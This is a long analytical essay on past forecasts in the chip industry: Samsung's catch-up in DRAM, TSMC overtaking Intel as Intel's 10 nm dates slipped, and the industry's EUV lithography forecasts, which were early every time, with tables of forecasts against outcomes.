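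The estimate of the starting gap is fairly reliable. Lee Jong Gil, the head of Samsung's chip research, put it at nearly five years in the Los Angeles Times' *The Asia Boom*, while The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* put it at four. The next three gaps are less certain because they come from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009). Accounts of Samsung's dates also differ by up to a year. Kim, for example, dates Samsung's development of the 1M chip to 1985, perhaps because "developed" can mean a finished design as well as a working chip.

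The six-month figure for the 4M chip probably understates the whole gap. According to *Jump to becoming*, a history by ETRI, the government institute involved, Korea's joint research project finished its 4M technology in February 1989, about a year after Japan and the United States. A month later the project reported an improved yield of 20%, still far too low for comfortable production. Yoshioka's study of Samsung's process technology, *韓国半導体産業の技術発展* (2006), puts the company a full generation, or two and a half to three years, behind in development and production until the 4M chip. These accounts all show Samsung catching up, but they differ on how close it had come by 1988.

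From the 16M generation onwards, which company was first depends on the milestone. Yoshioka separates four stages: a conference paper, an engineering sample, a commercial sample and a volume production line. For the 16M, 64M and 256M chips, Japanese companies were first with papers and engineering samples, and Samsung was first with commercial samples and volume production. Samsung nevertheless announced its 256M chip in August 1994 as the world's first fully working one. It did not lead at the conference stage until its 1-gigabit chip of 1996. A forecaster who judged companies by their research papers would therefore have recognised Samsung as the leader four years after it took the world lead in DRAM sales.

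Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, argues that mass production mattered more than being first to develop a chip. Success depended on investing heavily, increasing output quickly and steadily improving the process. The same was later true of flash memory, where Toshiba developed new generations first but Samsung mass-produced them first and took the market. Shin also rejects the idea that Korean companies skipped stages, because Samsung went through every DRAM generation in order, but faster than the companies ahead of it.

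Korea's gains in market share came later than its gains in technology. In 1987, when Samsung was perhaps a year behind in producing its first working chips, Korea had only 3% of world DRAM sales and Japan had nearly 80%. By 1991, Korea had almost 19% and Japan had 57%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*.

### How Samsung learned

Samsung's managers picked DRAM partly because the market was large and Japanese latecomers had just won it. They also thought DRAM designs were simple enough for a company to compete by mastering production, which was not true of microprocessors. It was also publicly known that chipmakers would reach each new generation mainly by shrinking features to about 70% of their previous size. Yoshioka points out that the basic physics and chemistry of the process changed little after the 64K and 256K generations, so engineers could apply most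 of what they learned from one chip to the next.

Samsung started with foreign designs, licensing 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron Technology, an American chipmaker, and other memory chips from Sharp of Japan. Korean companies signed 53 technology-transfer contracts between 1982 and 1986, 36 with American firms and 13 with Japanese ones (Mushkudiani 2000, *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*). Samsung began designing its own DRAMs with the 1M chip. Chon had thought this step would be the hardest for a buyer of foreign technology.

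Samsung learned to develop memory chips largely in California. In 1983 it opened a subsidiary in Santa Clara, which had about 150 employees and a small pilot line by the time of Dataquest's study. Engineers there developed new chips and corrected the production process before handing both to the factories in Korea. Many of Samsung's researchers had trained in the United States. Lee Jong Gil had a doctorate from Notre Dame and six years' experience in American electronics firms. Chin Dae-Je, who led the 16M project, had spent seven years at IBM. He expected IBM to object when he left in 1987, but it gave him a two-month bonus. He recalled colleagues telling him they wanted a strong competitor to break the Japanese monopoly in memory.

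Samsung could also buy the machines it needed. Dataquest estimated that American companies supplied 70% of the wafer-processing equipment for Korea's new plants and Japanese companies supplied the other 30%. By its count, Samsung had 19 steppers, which print a wafer one small area at a time, and 36 projection aligners, an older type of lithography machine. Being a generation behind was an advantage here because the leading chipmakers had already helped find and fix the machines' faults.

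Companies that bought chipmaking machines in the 1980s still had to work out many of the settings themselves, because the makers could promise that a machine would run but not that it would produce a good chip. For the 256K and 1M chips, engineers whom Samsung had hired from Japanese chipmakers as "technical advisers" led this work, while the engineers recruited in Korea concentrated on learning it. By the 16M generation, Samsung could develop its chips independently.

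Yoshioka suggests that Samsung was lucky to start before toolmakers had built this knowledge into their machines, because its engineers had to acquire it themselves. The explanation is plausible, but Yoshioka offers it tentatively, and one company's history isn't enough to show whether it is right.

Samsung's factory organisation also mattered. When yields were low, the company formed task forces of planners, researchers and production staff to check every possible cause under time pressure. Its yield on 4-megabit chips was reportedly above 80% by 1993.

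Hyundai had similar access to money and machines but did much worse at first. To avoid competing directly with the Japanese, it chose static memory (SRAM), which is harder to make than DRAM, and faulty designs kept its yields low until the end of 1985. It then switched to DRAM with designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but its yields on the 256K chip were below 30%. Hyundai improved after it learned a working process through a contract to make 256K chips for Texas Instruments, and it made its first profit in 1988. A forecast based only on how much each conglomerate planned to spend would have missed these differences.

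### Investing through the slump

Samsung started selling 64K chips just as the market collapsed. The price fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later, and by the end of 1986 the company had lost around 200 billion won ($250 million) on chips. In 1984 and 1985 it invested three times its semiconductor sales, and profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics covered much of the difference. Loans paid for about 80% of the Korean chip industry's investment up to 1986.

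Dataquest forecast that the four main Korean companies would cut their capital spending from $528 million in 1985 to $215 million in 1986 and $205 million in 1987, since most of their new plants were finished. But Korean purchases of chipmaking equipment alone reached $283 million in 1987, $710 million in 1988 and $1.25 billion in 1989, according to industry figures that Yoshioka collected. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same companies, but the forecast for 1987 was almost certainly too low. Samsung kept building and developing through the slump, while Daewoo cut its chip project drastically and never regained its position.

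This persistence could easily have ended in failure. It succeeded partly because most American companies left the DRAM business and the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up memory prices. No analyst could reasonably have forecast either event in 1983. The CIA's analysts saw that a conglomerate could survive several years of losses, but they could not have foreseen that the market would recover before Samsung's owners lost patience.

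### What the forecasters could have known

Most of what Samsung needed was visible in June 1983. The CIA's analysts listed Korea's cheap engineers, returning scientists, foreign licences and conglomerates that could absorb losses. They expected Korean orders for electronics production equipment to benefit American exporters, so they had no reason to think that the US government would block those sales. Japan's success in memory chips was also public by then and was one of Samsung's reasons for choosing DRAM.

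The forecasters' main mistake was to judge Korean technology as a whole, when a country can be far behind on average and still reach the front in one standard product such as memory. "Well behind" remained a fair description of Korean technology in general. Even in 1993, memory made up 84.7% of Korea's chip production but only 27.5% of world demand, and Korean companies sold hardly any microprocessors.

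The obstacles the analysts listed also mattered less for DRAM than for most other goods. The analysts inferred quality problems from the Pony, a Korean car, and from the number of Korean electronics products that American soldiers returned. Since DRAM buyers cared mainly about price and reliability, Samsung needed good yields more than a well-known brand. The small home market was not a great handicap either, since Korea exported 90% of its chip production in 1994.

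The analysts were right that Korea depended on foreign suppliers. Imports met 92% of Korean demand for chipmaking equipment in both 1987 and 1993. Korea was able to catch up in memory chips without making most of its own equipment because foreign suppliers kept selling to it.

Doubts about Korea continued after Samsung had caught up. In 1992 an official at the trade ministry questioned whether the country could support three DRAM makers when a 16M production line cost about $1 billion. Hitachi had supplied Goldstar with technology for two earlier generations but was refusing to share its 16M technology. The doubt was reasonable, since the government pushed Hyundai and LG to merge their chip businesses after the 1997 financial crisis. By the mid-1990s, forecasters could also extrapolate from Korea's market share. In July 1995 a Seoul newspaper reported a prediction that Korea would overtake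 Japan in DRAM by 1998, with 39% of the market against 37%. According to Shin, Korea overtook Japan in memory chips in 1999.

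## Taiwan's foundries and the overtaking of Intel, 1987 to 2020

TSMC started production in 1987 with technology about two and a half generations old. By 2018 it was making denser chips in volume than Intel, which had led the industry for most of the time in between. Samsung had caught up by making the same product as the leaders, whereas TSMC made only chips that other companies designed, which most of the industry hardly considered a business. Intel published forecasts about the foundries and about its own progress, and the forecasts about its own progress did more to obscure that TSMC would overtake it.

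### A company without a market

In 1975 Taiwan licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA that was about a generation behind. Engineers at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state laboratory, worked on it for twelve years but fell further behind. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recalled in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* that the process was two and a half generations behind when TSMC took it over. He explained that a laboratory with no real commercial production could not keep up with companies like Intel. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, puts the early gap at roughly two generations, perhaps because it counts a better process that TSMC added in 1988.

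The Dutch electronics company Philips bought 27.5% of TSMC and was the only large investor to join willingly. According to Dick James in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, a government fund put in 48.3%, and the government pressured Taiwanese companies to provide the rest. TSMC's first process for serious volume production was probably one it customised for Philips.

Chang chose the foundry model by elimination. Taiwan was weak in research, chip design, marketing and patents, so manufacturing was its only potential strength. The obvious objection was that nobody needed a foundry, because there were very few "fabless" companies, which design chips but have no factory. Established chipmakers would send work to TSMC only when a product was losing money anyway or when they were short of capacity, and in the second case they would take the work back once they had built more.

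Chang, TSMC's founder, recalled in 2007 that people in the industry had dismissed the idea. Because this is his own later recollection, it can't be scored like a dated forecast. But the sceptics' argument, as he reported it, described TSMC's first four years well. The company relied mainly on leftover orders from the big chipmakers and lost money in 1987 and 1990.

The sceptics wrongly assumed that the number of customers was fixed. Chang had known many designers at American companies who wanted to start their own companies but could not raise the money for a factory, and he hoped a foundry would let them do so without one. The number of fabless companies grew from fewer than a hundred before 1991 to nearly a thousand by 2007. TSMC's annual sales grew almost ninefold between 1990 and 1994.

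### Level in 2000, then behind again

By the 180 nm generation, around 2000, TSMC arguably matched the other leading manufacturers, according to TechInsights. It built its reputation with the next full generation, 130 nm, when chipmakers were replacing aluminium wiring with copper and needed a better insulator between the wires. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years, while TSMC had no experience with it. IBM chose an insulator that engineers spread over the wafer as a liquid, and TSMC's Taiwanese rival UMC joined IBM's consortium.

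At 180 nm, TSMC had used a liquid insulator similar to IBM's. The liquid passed every test in development, then caused failures in volume production. TSMC's head of research, Shang-Yi Chiang, therefore refused to try another liquid and chose an insulator from the toolmaker Applied Materials that forms from a vapour. IBM's material failed, and TSMC became the first company to ship chips with both copper and the new kind of insulator. Chiang put this down largely to luck in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

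Intel then pulled ahead through better transistors. It was the first to strain the silicon so that current flows faster, to build transistor gates from metal and a new insulator, and to make transistors three-dimensional. Chiang said that TSMC usually adopted such changes one generation later. In November 2014 Intel's manufacturing chief, William Holt, put the company's lead in these three advances at 3 to 3.5 years, using a projected date for the foundries' three-dimensional transistors. TSMC began producing three-dimensional transistors in the third quarter of 2015, nearly four years after Intel, so the estimate was sound.

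The gap in whole processes is harder to measure because the companies named their nodes differently. In 2017 Mark Bohr, Intel's best-known process engineer, proposed that every company publish its transistor density, calculated from two common building blocks of a chip. Pell, in *Intel on Moore’s Law*, reproduced the formula:

Density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

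The NAND gate is a small cell with four transistors, the scan flip-flop is a large cell, and the weights reflect their mix in typical designs. The measure favored Intel at the time, but independent laboratories can check the figures by taking a chip apart.

| Intel node / nearest TSMC node | Intel in volume | TSMC in volume | TSMC's position | Intel density (million per mm²) | TSMC density (rough) |
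|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm / 180 nm | 1999 | by 2000 | up to 1 year behind | – | – |
| 45 nm / 40 nm | 2007 | 2009 | 2 years behind | 3.3 | – |
| 32 nm / 28 nm | 2009 | 2011–12 | 2 to 3 years behind | 7.5 | – |
| 22 nm / 20 nm | 2011 | early 2014 | 2 to 3 years behind | 15.3 | – |
| 14 nm / 16 nm | 2014 | third quarter of 2015 | about 1 year behind | 37.5 | 24 |
| 10 nm / 7 nm | 2019 | 2018 | about 1 year ahead | 100.8 | 80 |
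| – / 5 nm | – | 2020 | further ahead | – | – |

Intel's densities come from the company's own slides, *10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017). The TSMC densities combine several sources and could easily be off by a fifth. Intel estimated that its rivals' 10 nm processes were half as dense as its own, which implies about 50 million transistors per square millimetre for theirs. TSMC said its 10 nm process had 2.1 times the gate density of its 16 nm process, and Cadence reported from a conference that TSMC engineers put the figure for 7 nm at more than 3.3 times.

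The table understates Intel's earlier lead, since its 14 nm process was about 50% denser than TSMC's 16 nm process. TSMC's 7 nm process was still slightly less dense than Intel's 10 nm process, but it was in production and Intel's was not. TSMC's 5 nm process followed in 2020.

### Bohr's forecast of a collapse

In April 2012, when Intel launched its first processors with three-dimensional transistors, Bohr told a reporter that "the foundry model is collapsing". TSMC had just announced that it would offer only one version of its 20 nm process, and Bohr took this as an admission of failure, according to EE Times' *Intel exec says fabless model “collapsing”*.

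Bohr's technical argument was about leakage, the current that gets through a transistor even when it is off. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel of silicon on and off. In a flat transistor the gate controls the channel only from above, so some current leaks through once the channel is very short. In a three-dimensional transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides, which gives much better control. Bohr believed that TSMC could not make FinFETs at 20 nm and that Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer, would therefore be unable to use the process. He also thought that transistors this small required designers and process engineers to work closely together, which is easier inside one company.

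Bohr's argument was self-serving but had some support, because TSMC could not make enough 28 nm chips for Qualcomm at the time. Even the analyst Handel Jones conceded that 28 nm yields were below expectations, though his rebuttal that June, *The fabless-foundry model will survive (at least through 14-nm)* (Jones, 2012), made the opposite forecast. Research managers at TSMC and GlobalFoundries, another foundry, had argued that chips would not need FinFETs until the 14 nm generation. Two days after the EE Times article, Chang told investors that TSMC would introduce FinFETs after a flat 20 nm process. SemiWiki (2012) quoted him in its own reply to Bohr.

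TSMC started volume production at 20 nm in early 2014, and the process brought in 21% of its revenue by the fourth quarter, as James recounts. Qualcomm used it for a modem and for two of its main phone processors, the Snapdragon 808 and 810. Jones was therefore right, and the only checkable part of Bohr's forecast was wrong within about two years.

Bohr was partly right about the engineering, since TSMC used flat transistors at 20 nm and adopted FinFETs years after Intel. But he assumed that TSMC's customers needed transistors as good as Intel's. Intel mainly sold processors whose speed justified a high price. By Chiang's figures, Intel could earn $20,000 from a wafer and TSMC only $4,000, so TSMC's customers cared more about cost and could accept a slower transistor.

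At the same event, Bohr said Intel had a way to make 10 nm chips with immersion lithography. He added that Intel would have loved to have EUV but was "not counting on it".

### Intel's dates for its 10 nm process

From 1999 to 2011, Intel introduced a new process generation every two years. Anyone who extended that pattern in 2012 would have expected 14 nm in 2013 and 10 nm in 2015. Intel's internal roadmap had the same dates, according to bit-tech's *Intel details 10nm, 7nm, 5nm process roadmap* (2012). The 14 nm process came a year late, and Intel then repeatedly postponed 10 nm.

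| When Intel gave the date | Planned volume production at 10 nm |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | 2015 |
| Before July 2015 | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| March 2017 | Second half of 2017, "on track" |
| Before April 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

Intel met the last date, with notebook processors in 2019. That was four years after the date on the 2012 roadmap and about three years after the date in the plan it replaced in 2015. The pattern of slips was not much help by the end either, because adding a year to every Intel date would have given the wrong answer for the last one.

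In January 2018 Intel confirmed that it had started shipping 10 nm chips in small volumes. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) describes them as small, unimpressive processors for a customer that Intel refused to name. These shipments did not fulfil the forecast, because chief executive Brian Krzanich had specified in 2015 that the date meant "millions of units and large volumes", as KitGuru reported.

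The March 2017 statement is the most striking of the series because the people running the project made it within nine months of the deadline and were still wrong by about two years. At the same event, Stacy Smith, who ran Intel's manufacturing, said the company had about a three-year lead. That was defensible as a description of past transistor advances, but keeping the lead depended on a 10 nm process that Intel could not yet run at an acceptable yield.

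### Why TSMC got ahead

The most direct cause was the size of the increase in transistor density that Intel attempted. Each extra pass in multipatterning makes a wafer more expensive, so Intel's engineers decided to fit far more transistors on each wafer to keep the cost per transistor falling. Intel had multiplied its density by 2.3, 2.1 and 2.5 in the three previous generations, and aimed for 2.7 at 10 nm. The tightest wiring was to repeat every 36 nm, which required a form of quadruple patterning that no company had used for wiring in production. Krzanich said in 2018 that some features needed as many as six exposures, and blamed this for the low yields.

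TSMC spread the same difficulties over several generations. It learned double patterning at 20 nm with flat transistors, then added FinFETs and called the result 16 nm. Density increased by a factor of 2.1 from 16 nm to 10 nm and about 1.6 from 10 nm to 7 nm. TSMC then introduced EUV on a few layers of a 7 nm process that was already in volume production, and used it on more layers at 5 nm, according to SemiWiki. If one of these changes went wrong, engineers had fewer possible causes to check.

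Intel's decision to do without EUV, often cited as part of the reason it fell behind, can't be the whole reason, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV. The two companies' processes had broadly similar densities. The biggest difference was how much each company had to learn at once to reach those densities.

Smaller steps suited TSMC's customers, above all Apple, which wanted a better process every year for its new phones. McKinsey's *The potential shake-up in semiconductor manufacturing business models* estimated that mobile chips took about 60% of leading-edge foundries' output in 2012. Revenue from these chips helped TSMC spend about $40 billion on plant and equipment as it nearly doubled its capacity between 2009 and 2014.

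Intel might have won some of that business, but Paul Otellini, its chief executive at the time, declined to make the chip for the first iPhone because Apple offered less than Intel forecast the chip would cost. In MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel*, he admits that the cost forecast was wrong and that the volume was a hundred times what anyone had expected. The forecasting error probably mattered more to TSMC's rise than anything Bohr said in 2012, since it left the largest new market for advanced chips to the foundries.

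TSMC's engineers also learned faster. Developing each generation of manufacturing process took about six rounds of making test wafers, measuring them and making corrections. Chiang's researchers worked in three shifts, so their wafers moved through the factory day and night, compared with eight hours a day at American companies. Chiang admitted that calling this a threefold advantage was an exaggeration, because night shifts are less effective. Still, other members of SEMATECH's board, whose companies took two years per generation, asked him how TSMC needed only one to one and a half years. Some of TSMC's engineers later took this experience to SMIC.

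Intel and TSMC also treated machine makers differently. Under Intel's "copy exact" rule, production factories reproduced the development team's machines and settings and then left them alone. This reduced risk, but it kept Intel from using better equipment that came out a year later, while TSMC could use it. Issues in Science and Technology describes how ASML built its lithography business partly with Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers that could not get early access to the best Japanese machines. TSMC later helped make EUV work in production. This part of the explanation is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for Intel's overambitious density target.

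Chiang disputes that TSMC had passed Intel by 2019, because Intel's transistors still performed better. After 2009 he had started a project to beat Intel on transistor performance, and he calls its failure one of the biggest regrets of his career. By 2022 he accepted that Intel was "a little bit behind", and said TSMC had done nothing special except avoid major mistakes. He may be too modest about TSMC, but the dates largely support his account.

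### A gap depends on two speeds

TSMC took about three years to get from 16 nm to 7 nm, while Intel took five to get from 14 nm to 10 nm. As a result, TSMC moved from about a year behind Intel to about a year ahead. If Intel had kept to its earlier two-year schedule after 2014, it would have had 10 nm in 2016, and TSMC would have been two years behind in 2018 even with the same progress. A forecaster who predicted TSMC's progress correctly could therefore still have been wrong about which company would lead.

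Few people forecast that Intel would fall behind. Merritt (2016) reported in *TSMC Details Silicon Road Map* that some observers in March 2016 thought TSMC's 7 nm process would only match Intel's 14 nm process, but TSMC's process turned out about twice as dense. Doubts about Intel became common only after its delays. AnandTech (2019) rightly called Intel's 2021 date for a 7 nm product very aggressive. In March 2022, Chiang observed that Intel was still at 10 nm.

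There were warning signs by 2015. Intel's 14 nm process had been late, the steps in density were getting larger, and there were rumours that Intel was postponing the installation of 10 nm equipment. These signs justified less confidence in Intel's dates, but hardly a prediction of a three-year delay, because Intel had overcome its trouble at 14 nm within about a year. A forecaster who was sure that TSMC would reach 7 nm in 2018 should have thought it as likely that TSMC would overtake Intel as that Intel would be late by two years or more. That probability was not negligible, but analysts who compared TSMC with Intel's roadmap as if the roadmap were certain were in effect setting it at zero.

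In 2026 Intel and TSMC are again introducing comparable processes at about the same time. Intel released its first 2 nm-class products one quarter before TSMC earned its first 2 nm revenue, but this doesn't show that Intel is ahead, because revenue arrives months after production starts. TSMC still has by far the larger business making chips for others, and has added three more processes to its roadmap, A13, A12 and N2U, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026, By The Numbers* (2026).

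## The industry's own forecasts for EUV lithography, 1997 to 2019

In 1997, the industry aimed to begin production with EUV lithography in about 2002, but production didn't begin until 2019. The forecasters were building the machines, paying for them or waiting to buy them. They had better information than any outside analyst, and their companies planned factories around these forecasts.

### Dates set by need

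In September 1997 the chipmakers Intel, Motorola and AMD launched a joint company, EUV LLC, to fund a three-year, $250 million research programme with three American national laboratories. In Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), a transcript of the announcement, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore said he thought optical lithography, which prints with lenses and visible or deep ultraviolet light, could serve two more chip generations but probably couldn't reach 100 nm. Two generations took five or six years, so chipmakers would need EUV in production by about 2002 to keep to Moore's law. The programme's schedule was meant to meet that date.

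Moore's date was therefore an estimate of when chipmakers would need EUV. It gave little indication of how long the machine would take to develop, which nobody had much basis for estimating. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel is prime mover to fund EUV litho project* (1997) reported that EUV LLC hoped to have a first test machine within 36 months. A Dutch account of the launch, published in Computable, put the first EUV chips in 2007, five years after Moore's date.

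Chipmakers and their suppliers also drew up a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), and published a new edition every two years. They worked out how small features had to be in each future year, then listed the technologies that might print them. Their definitions were unusually exact, so vague wording can't explain the errors. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) defines the start of production as the first shipment from a factory making more than 10,000 units, and says the machines must be available a year earlier. That edition expected a successor to optical lithography possibly by 2007 and considered one necessary by 2010. The 2003 edition of the lithography chapter moved the two dates to 2010, "although more likely later", and 2013. EUV was one of several candidates to succeed optical lithography.

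Intel was more confident and expected machines for manufacturing by 2005 (Intel, 2001). Two years later, it planned pilot production for 2007 or 2008 and mass production for 2009 (Halfhill, 2003, *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009*). IBM, which belonged to the same consortium, refused to give a date. It said, justifiably as it turned out, that nobody knew when the machines would be widely available, when suppliers could make enough defect-free masks, or how long the older technology would last.

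The table adds several later forecasts. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) gives the dates from EUV LLC and the machine makers. SemiWiki took two more from a talk by Wally Rhines, a chip-design software executive. The ITRS entry for 2005 uses the year for which EUV is listed as the first option in a chart reproduced by JEITA (2006), a Japanese industry association. The last forecast comes from Maria Marced, president of TSMC Europe, who said in New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress* that TSMC expected to have fixed the problems within two years. Where a forecast gives only a date for production-ready machines, the table adds one year, the time ITRS allowed before production. The outcome is 2019, when EUV entered high-volume production according to Yen, in *EUV lithography*.

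| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected first production | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gordon Moore, Intel | 2002 | 17 |
| About 1999 | EUV LLC | 2005 | 14 |
| 2001 | Intel | 2006 | 13 |
| 2001 | ITRS | 2007 to 2010 | 9 to 12 |
| 2003 | Intel | 2009 | 10 |
| 2003 | ITRS | 2010 to 2013 | 6 to 9 |
| Mid-2000s | ASML, Nikon and Canon | 2010 | 9 |
| 2005 | Industry forecast cited by Rhines | 2011 | 8 |
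| 2005 | ITRS | 2013 | 6 |
| 2006 | Industry forecast cited by Rhines | 2013 | 6 |
| 2012 | Maria Marced, TSMC Europe | 2014 | 5 |

Every forecast was too early. The ITRS entries were 6 to 12 years too early, and they are probably the fairest sample because they come from a regular series and nobody picked them for being wrong. Jos Benschop, who joined ASML in 1997 to start its EUV programme, once predicted volume production in 2006. *Making EUV*, ASML's history of the project (Hofman, 2022), quotes him admitting in 2019 that he had been off by 13 years.

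Between 1997 and 2006, the expected date slipped 11 years, from 2002 to 2013, or about 1.2 years per year. EUV was therefore expected to be seven years away in 2006, compared with five in 1997. From 2006 until production began in 2019, the date slipped only 6 more years, or a little under half a year per year. Over the whole period, it slipped 17 years in 22, an average of 0.77 years per year. This average would have been of limited use to a forecaster, because it is always below one for a technology that eventually arrives.

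It may be more useful to compare how long EUV actually took after each forecast with how long it was predicted to take. In 1997 Moore predicted 5 years, but it took 22, which is 4.4 times as long. For the other forecasts in the table, the ratio is between 1.6 and 3.6. Doubling Intel's 2003 forecast of six years would have given a date of 2015, which was still four years too early.

Sceptics made the opposite mistake. VerWey recounts that in 2005 several researchers declared that EUV was heading for failure, and a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with it. The forecast date was then slipping by more than a year each year, so a simple extrapolation would also have led to "never". When the best light sources had reached 80 watts, SemiWiki's Paul McLellan was still predicting that EUV would never work economically. The lithography expert Chris Mack bet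 a Lotus sports car that EUV would not be ready by a specific date, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos the Imperfect Art*.

By 2016 some chipmakers had become wary of giving dates for EUV. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that at that year's main lithography conference Intel gave no date, while Samsung and TSMC promised EUV only in the coming years. Production began three years later, so a forecast that it was a few years away would have been right for the first time in two decades.

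### What took so long

An EUV machine existed in some form for most of this period. The table shows how far each version was from being useful in a factory. AI Futures Project uses the 23 years from the consortium to 5 nm production as a base rate for China.

| Year | Milestone | Power, throughput or scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chipmakers found EUV LLC | No complete machine |
| 2001 | EUV LLC completes a full prototype | Research use |
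| 2006 | ASML ships two demonstration machines | Research use; first full-size test chips in 2008 |
| 2010 | ASML ships the NXE:3100, a pre-production machine, to Samsung | Probably 15 watts or less |
| 2013 | ASML ships the NXE:3300, its first production model | 10 to 15 watts in use in April 2014 |
| 2017 | ASML ships the NXE:3400B | 125 wafers an hour, with a 250-watt source |
| 2019 | First phones with EUV-made chips go on sale | Commercial volume |
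| 2020 | TSMC starts 5 nm production | ASML ships its 100th EUV machine |

The light source caused the longest delay. Nanowerk (2014) reported in April that the sources in use produced 10 to 15 watts, when volume production needed at least 100 to 125 watts and the goal was 250. A weaker source needs a longer exposure, because the wafer has to absorb a certain amount of light before the pattern forms. A 250-watt source let a machine process 125 wafers an hour. A 15-watt source would proportionally allow 7 or 8, perhaps a few more because moving the wafers takes the same time at any power.

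Low throughput made EUV much more expensive to use. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip needs 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with the older DUV machines. The nine EUV steps take about 4 minutes of machine time per wafer at 125 wafers an hour, but 72 minutes at 7.5 wafers an hour. The 34 DUV steps take about 6 minutes on today's fastest immersion machines, which also cost far less. So chipmakers were right to prefer multipatterning until the EUV source improved, even though it was awkward.

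Early tests of the tin-droplet source went well, and ASML's engineers thought for a while that the problem might be easier than they had feared. They then spent years trying to get 250 watts from a full-scale source. Customers kept comparing ASML's promises with the results, and Benschop recalled that they "practically crucified us" at a conference. The 2003 edition of the ITRS had already listed a powerful, affordable EUV source among the main difficulties, but it underestimated how long that difficulty would take to overcome.

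ASML had worried most about the mirrors. EUV light doesn't pass through glass, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors made of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum. Their shape has to be accurate to about the width of an atom. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after eight mirrors only about 6% (0.7⁸) reaches the wafer. The German optics company Zeiss showed that it could make such mirrors, and they dropped off ASML's list of critical problems fairly early.

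Masks also had to be mirrors. Halfhill describes a blank mask as a flawless stack of about 80 layers, and any flaw could appear on every chip. Intel's prototype inspection equipment could find bumps 11 nm high across a six-inch mask in 20 minutes, which Halfhill likened to finding every two-inch bump in an area the size of California. Conventional masks have a thin transparent cover, called a pellicle, that keeps dust out of focus. For years nobody had a pellicle that let enough EUV light through, so dust could land directly on the pattern.

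The photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, receives about a fourteenth as many photons from a dose of EUV light as from the same dose of DUV light, because each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy. The random variation in how many land on a given spot is therefore nearly four times as large relative to the average, which makes the edges of lines rougher. A less sensitive resist reduces this noise but needs more light, and the machines were already short of light.

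Reliability came last because engineers could not test a production machine thoroughly until the other parts worked. An EUV machine delivered to TSMC in early 2014 broke down within weeks and needed extensive repairs. Chipmakers also had to adapt their masks, resists and design software to the new machines, which Benschop estimated took one or two chip generations after the launch.

These problems had to be solved together, which helps explain why the missed forecasts were all too early. Suppose that source, mirrors, masks, resist and uptime each had an independent 80% chance of being ready by a given year. The chance that all five would be ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An engineer could easily be right that each one would probably be ready and still be wrong to expect a working machine that year. Hans Meiling of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that "every year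 it was always one more year".

High-NA, the next version of EUV, tests this explanation because much less of it was new. The machines have a larger numerical aperture but keep the same wavelength and kind of source. In SPIE's *For EUV, high-NA hopefully arrives on time*, Mark Phillips of Intel used this argument to predict a faster transition than the first one, which had taken almost a decade from the first production-type machine. In 2022 ASML expected high-volume manufacturing in 2025. By September 2026 Intel was using the machines in high-volume manufacturing, and they had processed more than a million wafers, according to ASML (2026). The forecast was less than a year late, if at all. But Intel is only one customer. TSMC is instead getting more out of its existing EUV machines, which SemiWiki attributes to doubts about high-NA's maturity and cost.

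### The end of optical lithography that kept moving

Most of the early dates for EUV depended on another forecast, that optical lithography was about to reach its limit. On a call in 1997, Moore recalled that experts had once put that limit at about one micron, or 1,000 nm. Chipmakers were by then starting production at 250 nm, and Moore expected optical methods to get down to about 125 nm. He also said that physical limits to transistor size "have a habit of receding as you get close to them". Intel's 10 nm chips, made without EUV, later had lines about 18 nm wide, a seventh of the limit Moore expected.

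Successive editions of the ITRS extended the expected life of optical lithography. In 2001 the forecast was that it would last through the 65 nm generation, and in 2003 through 45 nm. The 2005 lithography chapter kept 45 nm but added that new fluids, or splitting a pattern between two masks, might extend it to 32 nm. In the 2007 edition, 32 nm was the last generation expected to use optical lithography. Neisser and Wurm, two lithographers who worked on the roadmap, wrote in *ITRS lithography roadmap* (2012) that the industry still had not chosen between EUV, multipatterning and printing without masks for lines and gaps 22 nm wide (the 22 nm half-pitch).

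Harry Levinson of AMD made a better forecast than most because he stated what would prove it wrong. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002), he argued that 45 nm chips would need a successor technology unless some invention significantly changed how optical lithography worked, as immersion later did.

The industry had planned to move from 193 nm to 157 nm light, with machines due in 2005, but the 157 nm machines never reached production. The Rayleigh formula shows why the move was unnecessary. With air above the wafer, the numerical aperture can reach about 0.93, so the smallest feature at 157 nm is 0.25 × 157 / 0.93, or about 42 nm. Immersion machines, which put water above the wafer, reach about 36 nm with 193 nm light. Adding water to the existing kind of machine therefore allowed smaller features than switching to a new wavelength, which needed new lenses, masks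 and resists. In September 2005 experts at a meeting of more than 380 lithographers concluded that immersion was on track for volume production, according to *193nm Immersion litho on track for 45nm half pitch* (2005).

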